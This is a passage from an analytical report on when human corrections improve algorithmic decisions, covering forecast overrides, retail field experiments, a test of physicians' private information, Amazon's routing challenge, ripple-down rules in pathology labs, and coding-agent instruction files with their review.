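After upward changes, the median error fell but the mean rose, so a minority of very optimistic forecasts must have raised the mean. The researchers also measured errors as a percentage of actual sales, which makes upward changes look worse than they were. A forecast of 300 when sales are 100 is 200% too high, but a forecast of 100 when sales are 300 is only 67% too low. The share of changes made in the wrong direction does not have this problem, and it was only 6 percentage points higher for upward changes than for downward ones.

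Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the manufacturers' changes reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points, and that a ban on upward changes would have increased the gain to more than 20 points. The working paper's figures suggest that the larger gain is for the forecasts that staff lowered, and that the average over all the forecasts they changed would be about 9 points.

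The size of a change was a fairly good guide to whether staff had useful information. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74% of the larger half went in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller half. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so people make one only when they have good information. Forecasters seemed to make some small changes mainly to show that they were doing their job.

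Recording the reasons for each change would help test this explanation. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Without such a record, a company can't learn which reasons to trust or turn its best corrections into explicit rules.

At the retailer, upward changes to forecasts raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The staff were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than expected sales. Raising 500 to 550 can be sensible for that purpose even if 500 is the best forecast of sales. The staff had never defined this aim or worked out what risk of running out was acceptable, so their figures could still mislead colleagues. But an override may look like a mistake only because the reviewer and the researcher have different goals.

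Human changes can also improve a forecast only because the software's forecast was poor. When the retailer's staff lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 40.9% to 28.5%, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given an error of 24.5%. As Fildes and colleagues recognise, the staff may have been reacting to a poor formula rather than to news about the market. If so, better software would have made those changes unnecessary.

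A more recent analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less favourable to the forecasters. It combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones. There was only weak evidence that forecasters effectively used relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or predicted little.

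### Vetoing a decision or correcting its inputs

Those studies measured accuracy, and no experimenter controlled which changes took effect. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, measured profit in an experiment at an American auto parts chain. An algorithm flagged underperforming parts for removal from the chain's shelves, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The chain followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others (George Mason University, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, 2021). The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

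The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, but they were harmful for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority.

An algorithm has no sales history to use for a new part, but buyers can ask the part's suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its replacement parts and get them from the manufacturers, so a manufacturer knows how a part is selling before the chain does. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time. In this report's terms, what suppliers tell buyers is mostly unwritten knowledge. The experiment did not test whether these conversations caused the gain, but they are a better explanation than general good judgement, which should have helped with older parts as well.

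In a later experiment, described in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants at a spare parts chain could revise the demand forecasts that an inventory algorithm used as inputs. Allowing these revisions raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with automation alone.

The experiments may have differed in other ways, so they do not prove that correcting inputs is better than vetoing decisions. New products can't explain the improvement by themselves, since only 521 of the 17,476 products were in the growth stage. But there is good reason to expect correcting inputs to work better. A buyer who expects a part to sell slightly better than the forecast can enter a higher number and let the algorithm work out whether the difference is enough to change the decision, while a buyer who can only veto has to work that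 out alone.

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix also shows why private information is not enough. Let e be the error in the algorithm's forecast (forecast minus demand) and h the merchant's change to it. The squared error was e² and becomes (e + h)², so the difference is

h² + 2eh

The first term is never negative, because any change adds variation. The second is negative when the change opposes the error. In the experiment, with average bias set aside, the first term averaged 2,361 and the second −4,130, for a net improvement of about 1,768. For every unit by which merchants changed a forecast, a change of about 0.87 units was needed on average. Any value above 0.5 is an improvement, which is equivalent to the earlier rule that a change must be less than twice as large as it should have been. A merchant who has real news but changes the forecast by three times as much as the news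 warrants therefore makes it worse.

The 10% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about two-thirds of the net profit gain from merchants' changes. The top 30% accounted for slightly more than all of it, because the changes lost money on some low-margin products. Yet among established products, merchants changed 79% of the forecasts for low-margin products and 82% of those for high-margin ones. The chain could apparently have had the whole benefit by asking merchants to review only the 30% of products with the highest margins. A cutoff chosen after seeing the results will look better than it is, so the chain would need to test it on new data.

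### A test for private information

A person can have useful information and still predict worse than a formula, as someone does who hears of a promotion but makes a crude guess at its effect. Comparing the accuracy of people and models therefore cannot settle whether people know something the model doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that can, at least in part:

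1. Find pairs of cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the model can see.
2. Measure how accurate the human predictions were for these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two human predictions.
4. Measure the accuracy again, and repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how often the shuffled predictions did as well as the real ones.

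When two cases have identical model inputs, a person's predictions for them can be swapped to test whether the person knows something more. If the person has only the information in those inputs, swapping should help accuracy as often as it hurts. If accuracy nearly always falls, the person must have been telling the cases apart using information missing from the inputs.

Suppose a doctor decides whether to admit or discharge 40 patients, who form 20 pairs, with identical test results within each pair. The hospital later learns which patients needed admission.

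| Pairs | Doctor's decisions | What the patients needed | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Same for both | Anything | None |
| 3 | One admitted, one discharged | Same for both | None |
| 5 | One admitted, one discharged | Only the admitted patient needed it | Two right decisions become wrong |

Only the last five pairs matter. A shuffle equals the doctor's record only if all five coins land tails, which happens once in 32 times, or about 3%. That is fairly good evidence of private information. If the doctor had got one of the five pairs the wrong way round, shuffled decisions would do at least as well 19% of the time, which is weak evidence. (Alur and colleagues count ties as half, which makes both percentages smaller.)

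The test covered 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The model used the nine facts behind the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that includes blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Physicians admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% of all the patients turned out to need admission, and 55% of the physicians' decisions were right. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and included 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians.

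The physicians nevertheless passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, a swap would have made the physicians' record worse in 42 and better in 2. Fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 did as well as their actual record. The physicians could apparently tell some of these patients apart, perhaps by asking whether a patient took blood thinners, which can worsen bleeding but are not part of the score.

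The simple rule was still right more often, so this does not prove that the physicians should make the final decision. The best system might combine the two. The test covers only those nine facts, so it also does not show that the knowledge is tacit or out of a machine's reach. If a patient's record lists a blood thinner, a model with access to the record could use that information.

Decisions can also affect the outcomes that researchers judge them by. Alur and colleagues counted admission as right if, for example, the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding. Patients in hospital have more chance to get such treatment, which could make the physicians look better informed than they were. The researchers reduced this problem by also counting patients who died or came back within 30 days. It also helped that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on the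 treatment.

The test would be harder to apply to plans. It needs outcomes, so somebody would have to record how patients fared before it could show whether physicians' choices between radiotherapy plans reflected facts about those patients. It also needs similar cases, and no two plans look alike to a coding agent that has read a whole repository. One solution is to match plans that a model gives the same chance of success, then test whether reviewers' approvals help predict which ones succeed. A team would need many plans, since even in the hospital study only 44 in 1,000 pairs carried any information.

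### Learning from delivery drivers

Parcel drivers, too, often depart from the routes that Amazon's software computes for their vans, as *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) notes. In March 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a competition to learn from the routes that drivers actually took. Merchán, Arora and colleagues wanted methods that would capture experienced drivers' tacit knowledge, as they explain in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022).

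Entrants received 6,112 routes that drivers had completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, averaging 148 stops each. The data included the order in which the driver visited the stops, the estimated travel time between every pair of stops, parcel sizes, delivery windows, and the planning zone of each stop. Amazon had graded each route high, medium or low, considering the driver's experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. The entrants' programs had to propose an order for the stops on 3,072 other routes, all graded high.

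The competition's organisers scored each proposed route by how much it differed from the order the driver chose. An exact copy scored zero, and a misplaced stop added a larger penalty if it was a long drive from the stop that belonged there. Finding a faster route than the driver's did not improve a program's score. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the competition for leaving out the cost of the route, which is one of the industry's main concerns.

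The drivers' routes were slower than they could have been, at least on paper. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021) examined 1,107 high-graded routes on which the driver delivered every parcel. On average, the drivers' routes took 3 hours and 24 minutes of driving, 12.9% longer than the 3 hours and 1 minute that the fastest possible order would have taken.

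Cook and colleagues won the $100,000 first prize with a program that looks for fast routes that obey rules the team found by studying the drivers' past routes. The program starts with a more or less random route, removes three or four links between stops and reconnects the pieces in a different order. It keeps the new version only if it is faster and breaks the rules no more than before. When it compares finished routes, one unit of rule-breaking counts as much as 25 minutes of driving.

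Another team tried using machine learning to find the patterns, but *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) reports that about 6,000 routes were too few for this to beat ordinary route optimisation. The team instead used optimisation to order the zones, then the stops within each zone. It also reversed some sequences because, all else being equal, drivers tended to visit stops with more packages first.

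Such patterns may reflect what drivers know or only their habits. Amazon drew the zones itself, and a driver may finish one before starting the next because the warehouse sorted and loaded the parcels by zone. Cook and colleagues mention sorting and loading among the constraints that travel times leave out. If so, a planner should follow the pattern, but Amazon did not need its drivers' routes to discover it. Drivers may visit stops with many packages first to make room in the van, or just out of habit.

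The data also make it hard to isolate what the drivers contributed. Drivers started with a route from Amazon's software, but the published data do not include that route, so a program that copies the final order may be copying Amazon's planner as much as the driver. Amazon also shifted the locations and removed the drivers' identities, which was a reasonable way to protect privacy but must have made it harder to learn what an experienced driver would know, such as which gate is locked or which street has nowhere to park. A one-day road closure, the driver's version of the broken-leg case, would look like noise.

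More recent work tries to recover the drivers' reasons as well as their routes. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of possible rules. It then looks for costs, and a reward for following each rule, that would make the experts' actual decisions as close to optimal as possible. For example, a driver might take a 200-minute route that finishes each zone in turn instead of a 180-minute route that crosses between zones. If finishing each zone in turn is the driver's only rule, following it must be worth at least 20 minutes to the driver for the choice to make sense. Across three case studies, including the Amazon data, learning rules together with costs gave better predictions.

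A result in this form is easier to question than a copied route, because a manager can ask whether finishing each zone is worth 20 minutes. The method cannot determine this, since a driver who avoids a street because of a locked gate and one who avoids it out of habit would produce the same reward. The analysts also have to propose the candidate rules, so the list will omit any reason that none of them thinks of.

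A pattern that is more common on routes Amazon graded highly than on others may be worth copying, but only 102 routes had a low grade, and drivers may have earned high grades partly by doing what Amazon expected. An experiment like the car parts chain's would be more convincing. Amazon could use the drivers' usual order on a random selection of routes and the faster computed order on the rest. It would then have to compare the number of failed deliveries and the length of the whole working day, including time spent parking and searching for parcels. If the computed routes were still 23 minutes faster, the drivers' order would probably be habit.

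## How pathologists' corrections became rules

In the early 1990s, a hospital laboratory in Sydney began recording the reasons for corrections in a form that software could use, whereas the forecasting companies kept no effective record of why staff changed a forecast. When a doctor at the laboratory corrected a comment drafted by the software, the doctor also selected the facts that made the comment wrong. The software then applied the correction to later patients with the same facts. This method, called ripple-down rules, deals with comments on laboratory tests rather than plans. Laboratories were still using it almost thirty years later.

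### Judging a case and stating a rule

An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually written as if-then rules. In the 1980s, a knowledge engineer normally interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. Specialists had little time for this, and Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, adds that some were unwilling or unable to put everything relevant into words. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, observe that experts are usually good at judging cases but not at stating their knowledge in the abstract.

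Mistakes were also hard to repair. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, clinicians who disagreed with MYCIN, an early medical expert system, had trouble finding the rules behind its decisions. A second program, TEIRESIAS, explained those decisions and helped clinicians amend the rules.

Paul Compton, a computer scientist, maintained GARVAN-ES1, a system that had interpreted thyroid tests in Sydney since 1984. In *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013), Compton recalls that its accuracy rose from 96% to 99.7% over four years, while its knowledge base doubled in size. The gain of 3.7 percentage points therefore took about as much new material as reaching the original 96%. The rules also interacted, so a small change to one could have large effects elsewhere.

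Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, blamed these problems on how experts respond when asked for a rule. In their view, experts always justify a decision instead of reporting how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context. A pathologist may cite a low hormone level to explain why a patient is not healthy, but will cite something else to explain why the patient has one disorder rather than another with the same low level. Both answers are adequate in context, but difficulties begin when an engineer turns one of them into a general rule. Like Polanyi, Compton and Jansen doubted that experts can say how they judge, but they thought the reasons experts offer were still worth keeping.

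"Never" is a strong conclusion to draw from maintaining one system. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* also calls for an experiment to test whether tools such as ripple-down rules are an effective response to this view of knowledge. The method needs only the weaker assumption that an expert looking at two cases can name a difference that matters.

### Two corrections to a thyroid system

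Ripple-down rules work as follows:

1. The system applies its rules to a new case and drafts a conclusion.
2. An expert reviews the conclusion. If it is right, nothing changes.
3. If it is wrong, the expert gives the right one. The system finds the rule responsible and retrieves its cornerstone case, which is the stored case that prompted someone to write that rule.
4. The expert picks one or more features that distinguish the new case from the cornerstone case.
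5. The system adds a rule with those features as an exception to the old rule, and stores the new case with it.

The expert leaves the old rule unchanged and adds an exception to it. The exception can change the conclusion only for cases that the old rule would otherwise have decided, so the expert does not have to think about the rest of the system.

Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, give an example from a reconstruction of GARVAN-ES1 that uses three measurements: T3, a thyroid hormone; FTI, an index of the level of another thyroid hormone; and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The diagnoses are identified only by number, except for 00, which means no thyroid disorder.

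At the start, the system gives diagnosis 32 to patients with low T3 and low FTI, unless their TSH is high, in which case it gives diagnosis 11. Case 41 has low T3, low FTI and high TSH, so the system gives 11. The expert says it should be 15. The cornerstone case for diagnosis 11 is case 25, and Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences:

| | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | No | Yes |
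| Ovulatory | Yes | No |
| Borderline TSH reading | Missing | High |

The expert chooses "sick", and the system adds an exception: if the patient is sick, give diagnosis 15.

Case 79 also has low T3 and low FTI, but its TSH result is missing. The exception for high TSH doesn't apply, so the system gives diagnosis 32. The correct diagnosis is 14, according to the paper's table and tree (its text gives 01). This time the cornerstone is case 2, in which TSH was normal and the patient was not recorded as hypothyroid. The expert chooses the missing TSH and "hypothyroid" as conditions for the new rule, and adds "sick". Both patients were sick, so the last condition doesn't distinguish them, but it does narrow the rule.

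Without the branches that neither case needed, the tree now looks like this:

- Diagnosis 00
  - If T3 is low and FTI is low: diagnosis 32
    - If TSH is high: diagnosis 11
      - If the patient is sick: diagnosis 15 (added for case 41)
    - If TSH is missing and the patient is hypothyroid and sick: diagnosis 14 (added for case 79)

At each level, the system takes the first rule that fits, then checks the exceptions beneath it. The last rule that fits gives the diagnosis.

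The rule "If the patient is sick, give diagnosis 15" works because the system consults it only after finding low T3, low FTI and high TSH, the context in which the expert gave the patient's sickness as a reason. It would be a bad general rule, because the patient in case 2 was also sick and the correct diagnosis was 32.

The expert could have chosen "not ovulatory" instead, which would have separated cases 41 and 25 equally well. But that feature is true of every man, so every man with the same three results would have received diagnosis 15. The software can check that a feature distinguishes two cases, but the expert has to know whether the difference is medically relevant.

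### From one hospital to 28 million reports a year

The first ripple-down system in routine use was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* dates it to 1991–1995. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. A pathologist checked the comments. The system began with about 200 rules and ended with about 2,000, all built by a registrar, a doctor training in chemical pathology. Kang and colleagues report that the laboratory needed a programmer only to set up the data at the start.

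If 100 comments a day was typical of all four years, the registrar added roughly one rule for every 50 to 80 commented reports. This ratio is not an error rate, because unnoticed mistakes led to no rules and some rules will have covered reports that previously had no comment. PEIRS ended when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases.

PEIRS could give only one conclusion per case, which is awkward when a report covers several kinds of test. A later version lets several rules apply at once. The expert must then distinguish the new case from every stored case that could reach the new rule, but according to Richards, the rule is usually precise enough after comparison with two or three stored cases.

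Members of the PEIRS group and others founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives figures from the company's documents: more than 90 sites, more than 800 knowledge bases written by users, and more than 28 million patient reports a year. The largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training, and the median time to add one is a minute or two.

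That speed is plausible. In one knowledge base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or just under two minutes a rule. But this excludes the time pathologists spent spotting each error and thinking of the reason for it, which may be most of the work.

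The company's customers now issue more than 80% of these reports without a person validating them. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Ver 8.1* (2020) explains that the expert reviews the first report of each kind and may then let the software release later ones automatically. These pathologists mostly review types of comment rather than individual comments, as the pathologist at St Vincent's did.

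### Developers' figures and outside evidence

Nearly all these numbers come from people who invented, studied or sold the method. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* discloses that Compton owns a small stake in Pacific Knowledge Systems. The company's activity logs are better evidence than recollection, and *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) uses them to show that experts keep adding rules for years. But a log of added rules can't show whether the resulting reports were right.

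Gaines and Compton provide a more direct test of accuracy. They cite a study that divided 9,514 thyroid cases into 8,000 for building rules and 1,514 for testing them, and compare its results with those of Induct, their own program for learning ripple-down rules from data:

| How the rules were made | Rules | Errors on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, as ripple-down rules | 550 | 2.8% |
| By ID3, a learning program | 502 | 2.7% |
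| By Induct | 195 | 2.3% |

On a similar set of thyroid cases, Kang and colleagues found that always answering "no conclusion" would be wrong 23% of the time, so all three methods did much better than that default. The hand-made rules did about as well as the others, even though the expert had responded to one mistake at a time while the programs used statistics on thousands of cases. The programs also needed those cases to be labeled with the right answers before they could begin. A laboratory that is just starting may have an expert but no such collection.

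Evidence from outsiders is scarcer. Richards mentions an independent survey that confirmed the value of the reports to general practitioners, but gives no figures from it. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* cites a 2016 study in which the comments improved detection of familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol. Edwards, who co-wrote the study, had also worked on PEIRS. *Industrial Applications* also reports that Medscope, an Australian service that uses the rules to review patients' medicines, finds more potential problems than pharmacists do, but this is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate.

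IBM researchers compared ripple-down rules with three other methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four performed similarly on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, but ripple-down rules did much better on addresses from the whole country. One of the original programmers of PEIRS had introduced the method to IBM. According to the survey, someone with earlier experience of ripple-down rules had promoted them in all but one of the known industrial uses. This is a little surprising, because the method takes only days to learn.

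There is therefore good evidence that experts can turn their corrections into working rules and will keep doing so. Much less evidence compares their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose laboratories use another system.

### What a correction cannot keep

A correction starts only when someone notices an error. If the software releases a report automatically, the next person who could notice it is the doctor who ordered the test. That doctor probably knows more about the patient than the pathologist does, but less about the test.

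In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make the software flag cases that needed human review. For each path through the rules, the system records the values each feature has taken, and it warns when a new case has a value outside that record. In an earlier study, the group had rebuilt 600 rules by hand with these warnings switched on. The system warned about every error, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in some 40% of cases. A reviewer could still have skipped more than half the reports without missing an error.

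The warnings did less well in a larger test, in which programs stood in for the experts, catching many errors but not all. One weakness is that the system checks each feature separately. Compton and colleagues recall a story, possibly apocryphal, about an expert system that classified a man as pregnant because nobody had given it the rule that only women can be. If a path has already handled some men and some pregnant patients, a pregnant man would trigger no warning, because neither value is new.

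The distinguishing feature must also be in the system's data. If two patients have identical records but need different diagnoses, no rule can separate them. Gaines and Compton suggest obtaining a missing test result, offering alternative diagnoses, or adding a new feature to the records. Experts at St Vincent's added features, including some new concepts. A program learning from a fixed database could not have added them.

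But a new feature helps only if somebody fills it in. A pathologist puzzled by a result might phone the ward and learn that a nurse took the blood from an arm with a drip in it, which diluted the sample. The pathologist can correct that report, but unless the request form includes a field for drips, no rule can distinguish the next diluted sample from an undiluted one with the same results. Ripple-down rules preserve unwritten knowledge about how to interpret facts, but someone still has to supply the facts about each new patient.

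Exceptions also pile up, because in the purest versions of the method nobody ever changes or deletes a rule. Each correction is local, so an expert may have to make the same one again in another branch, although Richards notes that commercial versions can copy a correction to other rules that give the same wrong conclusion. When Gaines and Compton ran Induct on all 9,514 thyroid cases, it accounted for them perfectly with 174 rules, compared with the expert's 550. The gap in the number of conditions is smaller, 478 compared with 731, because the expert's rules were shorter. The expert seems to have made the smallest distinction that would fix each case. The extra rules do little harm as long as adding a rule stays quick as the system grows, but nobody could easily read 16,000 rules to find out a laboratory's policy.

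Old corrections can also go out of date. Gaines and Compton divided ten years of thyroid cases (43,472) into eight successive blocks. Rules that Induct learned from the first block were wrong for 4.3% of cases in the second block and 12.3% in the last. Gaines and Compton linked a particularly unpredictable period around 1984 to changes in the hospital's procedures. The check against stored cases doesn't prevent this problem, because it keeps new rules from changing earlier decisions, including those that were mistaken or no longer apply.

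### Criticising air campaign plans

In the 1990s, Valente, Blythe and colleagues at the University of Southern California worked with Air Force planners at the Pentagon to build INSPECT, a tool for actual plans. *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems* describes the tool. People wrote the plans and the software reviewed them, a reversal of the usual roles. Each plan was a hierarchy, running from national goals through objectives such as "attain air superiority" down to particular tasks.

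INSPECT checked plans for contradictions, such as objectives whose timing conflicted, and for tasks that no available aircraft could perform. Air Force doctrine also requires every campaign to have certain kinds of objective, such as protecting one's own forces. INSPECT could report any that were missing because somebody had already written down what a complete plan contains. It explained each problem and suggested possible fixes, and the planner decided what to do. Valente and colleagues report that it found unintentional errors in every plan their experts produced, which is impressive, though they developed the tool themselves.

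The planners insisted that the criteria for a good plan change with the situation, the user's preferences and the institution's practices, so a fixed set of checks would not have been enough. The researchers noticed that many criticisms of plans follow a few general patterns, and built a second tool, PSMTool, which uses those patterns to guide a person through adding a new check. In preliminary tests at Fort Leavenworth, Army officers with very little training added significant new checks to a similar tool for army plans, which previously only a knowledge engineer could have done.

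The tool gave these officers a pattern to fill in, so the general criteria they stated may count less against Compton and Jansen's view of experts than they seem to. The Air Force planners also made some of their own standards explicit only when they had something concrete to react to. The researchers worked with them on a grammar for objectives, using fewer than 30 verbs, so that INSPECT could read them. In the process, the planners realised that "conduct operations", which they often wrote, meant nothing as an objective, because everything in a campaign is an operation.

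Ripple-down rules are harder to apply to plans than to laboratory comments. A diagnosis is a single label, but the parts of a plan depend on one another, so changing the first step may make the fifth one wrong. Compton and colleagues proposed storing the partly finished state of a case each time a rule applied, so that an expert could correct one stage without disturbing the earlier ones. They were still testing whether this was feasible when they wrote. Richards lists planning and configuration among the problems researchers have since extended the method to.

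### Rules around another system

A simpler option is to let another system produce the answer, which stands unless a reviewer has written a ripple-down rule that changes it. *Paul Compton's home page* calls this a wrapper. In 2009, researchers used a wrapper to detect duplicate invoices more accurately. In 2023, Guan, Suryanto and colleagues put one around a machine-learning model that assessed credit risk, and experts wrote rules for cases that the model got wrong because it had seen too few examples.

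Compton notes that the system inside the wrapper could be anything that processes cases, which in principle includes a language model that drafts plans. To block the forbidden network connection, a developer could add the rule "if the plan connects these two services, reject it". Someone would first have to define features of a plan that software can test reliably, which is much harder than reading a TSH value. Instructions written in ordinary language for a coding agent avoid that work but don't automatically come with the stored cases. Each time a team changed the model, a wrapper would let them rerun every plan that had prompted a correction and see which mistakes had come back.

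## Instruction files that carry team knowledge to coding agents

The laboratory in Sydney kept each correction as a rule that its software applied automatically, but software teams mostly keep theirs as prose. When a reviewer sees a coding agent break an unrecorded convention, someone can add a line about it to an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents will read at the start of every later session. This is an easy way to pass unwritten knowledge to a planner, but it works only if the line is right, the agents follow it and somebody updates it when the project changes.

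### From a review comment to the next plan

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, collected 184 rules from instruction files in open-source projects. The rules specify which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. One rule, shortened here, is "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it". MUI is Material UI, a library of ready-made web page parts such as buttons and menus. The project's code still imported MUI in 132 places when the developers wrote the rule.

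Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a calendar to a page. The agent finds MUI throughout the code and plans to use MUI's calendar. Nothing in the repository suggests that this is wrong, but the reviewer was at the meeting where the team decided to drop MUI, so she rejects the plan and explains why. The agent corrects the plan, but the exchange won't carry over to its next session, when a colleague who missed the meeting might approve the same mistake. She therefore adds a rule against using MUI to AGENTS.md. The next agent reads the rule before planning and looks for an alternative, or uses the replacement library if she has named one.

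Many rules probably begin this way. Ghimire and Damian cite a survey by Cai and others in which developers said they changed rules mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding another prohibition.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is a first-hand account from OpenAI. Starting in August 2025, a team there used Codex, the company's coding agent, to write every line of an internal product. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Lopopolo writes that anything the agent cannot access while running "effectively doesn't exist", including chat threads and what people know but haven't written down. The team therefore kept moving such knowledge into the repository. It turned review comments and bug reports into documentation or tools, and stored plans for complex work in the repository with a log of the decisions made along the way.

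The team's first attempt, one big AGENTS.md, failed. The file took up room the agent needed for the task, agents could not tell which rules mattered or were still true, and people stopped maintaining it. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. OpenAI sells Codex, and the account has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of how such a loop can work than of how much it helps.

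### Saved preferences and automatic tests

A system can also save corrections without anyone writing a rule. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser interface in which people edit an agent's plans and drafts before it acts. If the user gives a reason for an edit, the system saves it in a file called MEMORY.md, which the agent uses in later runs. In one demonstration, a user asked for a lighter email reply with emoji, and the agent wrote its next reply in the same style without a reminder. Both replies seem to belong to one continuous session, so the demonstration doesn't show that the saved file caused the second reply's style. The researchers did not run a controlled user study.

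The demonstration also shows a risk, because the second email might have gone to someone who would not welcome emoji. Ripple-down rules avoid this by requiring the expert to name a feature that distinguishes the new case from an old one. A saved preference has no such condition unless the user thinks to add one. Personal memory is also the wrong place for the ban on MUI, because the ban has to reach colleagues' agents too. A shared file can reach those agents, and it at least lets colleagues object to the ban.

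A team can instead enforce the ban with a linter, a program that checks source code against fixed rules. Lopopolo's team does this when documentation falls short. Its linters restrict which layers of the program may depend on which others, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent learns the rule when it breaks it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports results for ContextCov, a tool that turns rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules only in the agent's prompt.

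But a linter inspects code, not plans, so it would reject MUI's calendar only after the agent had built the page around it. Many rules are also too imprecise to check automatically. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule but could check only 176 of them against the code, partly because some named parts of the program that did not correspond to any folder. Their checker reported that 51 of the 184 rules were already broken on the day the developers wrote them. Human reviewers confirmed 33 of those reports, and in most of the others the check did not match what the rule meant. A linter that banned MUI outright would also fail on the 132 existing imports until somebody listed them as exceptions.

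Prose rules may be enough where agents reliably follow them. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files with 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. A team could therefore track which rules agents ignore and automate those first.

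### Who reviews the rules

A mistake in an instruction file can affect every later plan, so the file seems to deserve more careful review than any single plan. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 popular GitHub repositories. In 721 of them, nobody except the author left a meaningful comment. In another 949, reviewers commented only on other parts of the change. Reviewers commented on the instruction file in the remaining 1,200, but raised a concern about it in only 792. The paper reports that 71.9% of the pull requests had no substantive review of the instruction file, though these counts imply 72.4%.

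The figure could understate neglect, because the researchers included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author. It could also overstate neglect, because a reviewer who reads a file carefully and approves it without criticism counts as not having reviewed it substantively. Reviewers had reasons to overlook these files. In 69% of the pull requests, the author had also changed other files, usually including code. In 67%, the author only added instructions, so there was often no earlier version to compare them with.

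The researchers also sorted the concerns that human and AI reviewers raised. These are some of the categories, as shares of all the comments from each kind of reviewer:

| Concern | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The instruction is obvious or useless | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
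| The content is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or source | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, layout or formatting | 2.8% | 19.0% |

The paper's introduction says the figures of 24.6% and 5.4% cover completeness and factual correctness together, but its detailed results show that they cover completeness alone. AI reviewers also left more comments that raised no concern, often summaries of the change. Among comments that did raise a concern, about 33% of the human ones and 9% of the AI ones were about missing content. The gap resembles the one in clinical notes, where models found added facts much more easily than missing ones.

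### Testing AI reviewers

These figures show what AI reviewers usually comment on, which may differ from what they can find. Yang and colleagues therefore built a benchmark from the human comments. Two people checked each concern against the code, the replies and what the pull request's author did next, and removed 25 that were mistaken, leaving 1,962. Three agents then reviewed the pull requests that the researchers could reconstruct, which accounted for 1,912 of these concerns. The agents had access to the whole repository and each pull request's title and description.

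| Agent | Model | Human concerns matched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75 (3.9%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (3.2%) |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 25 (1.3%) |

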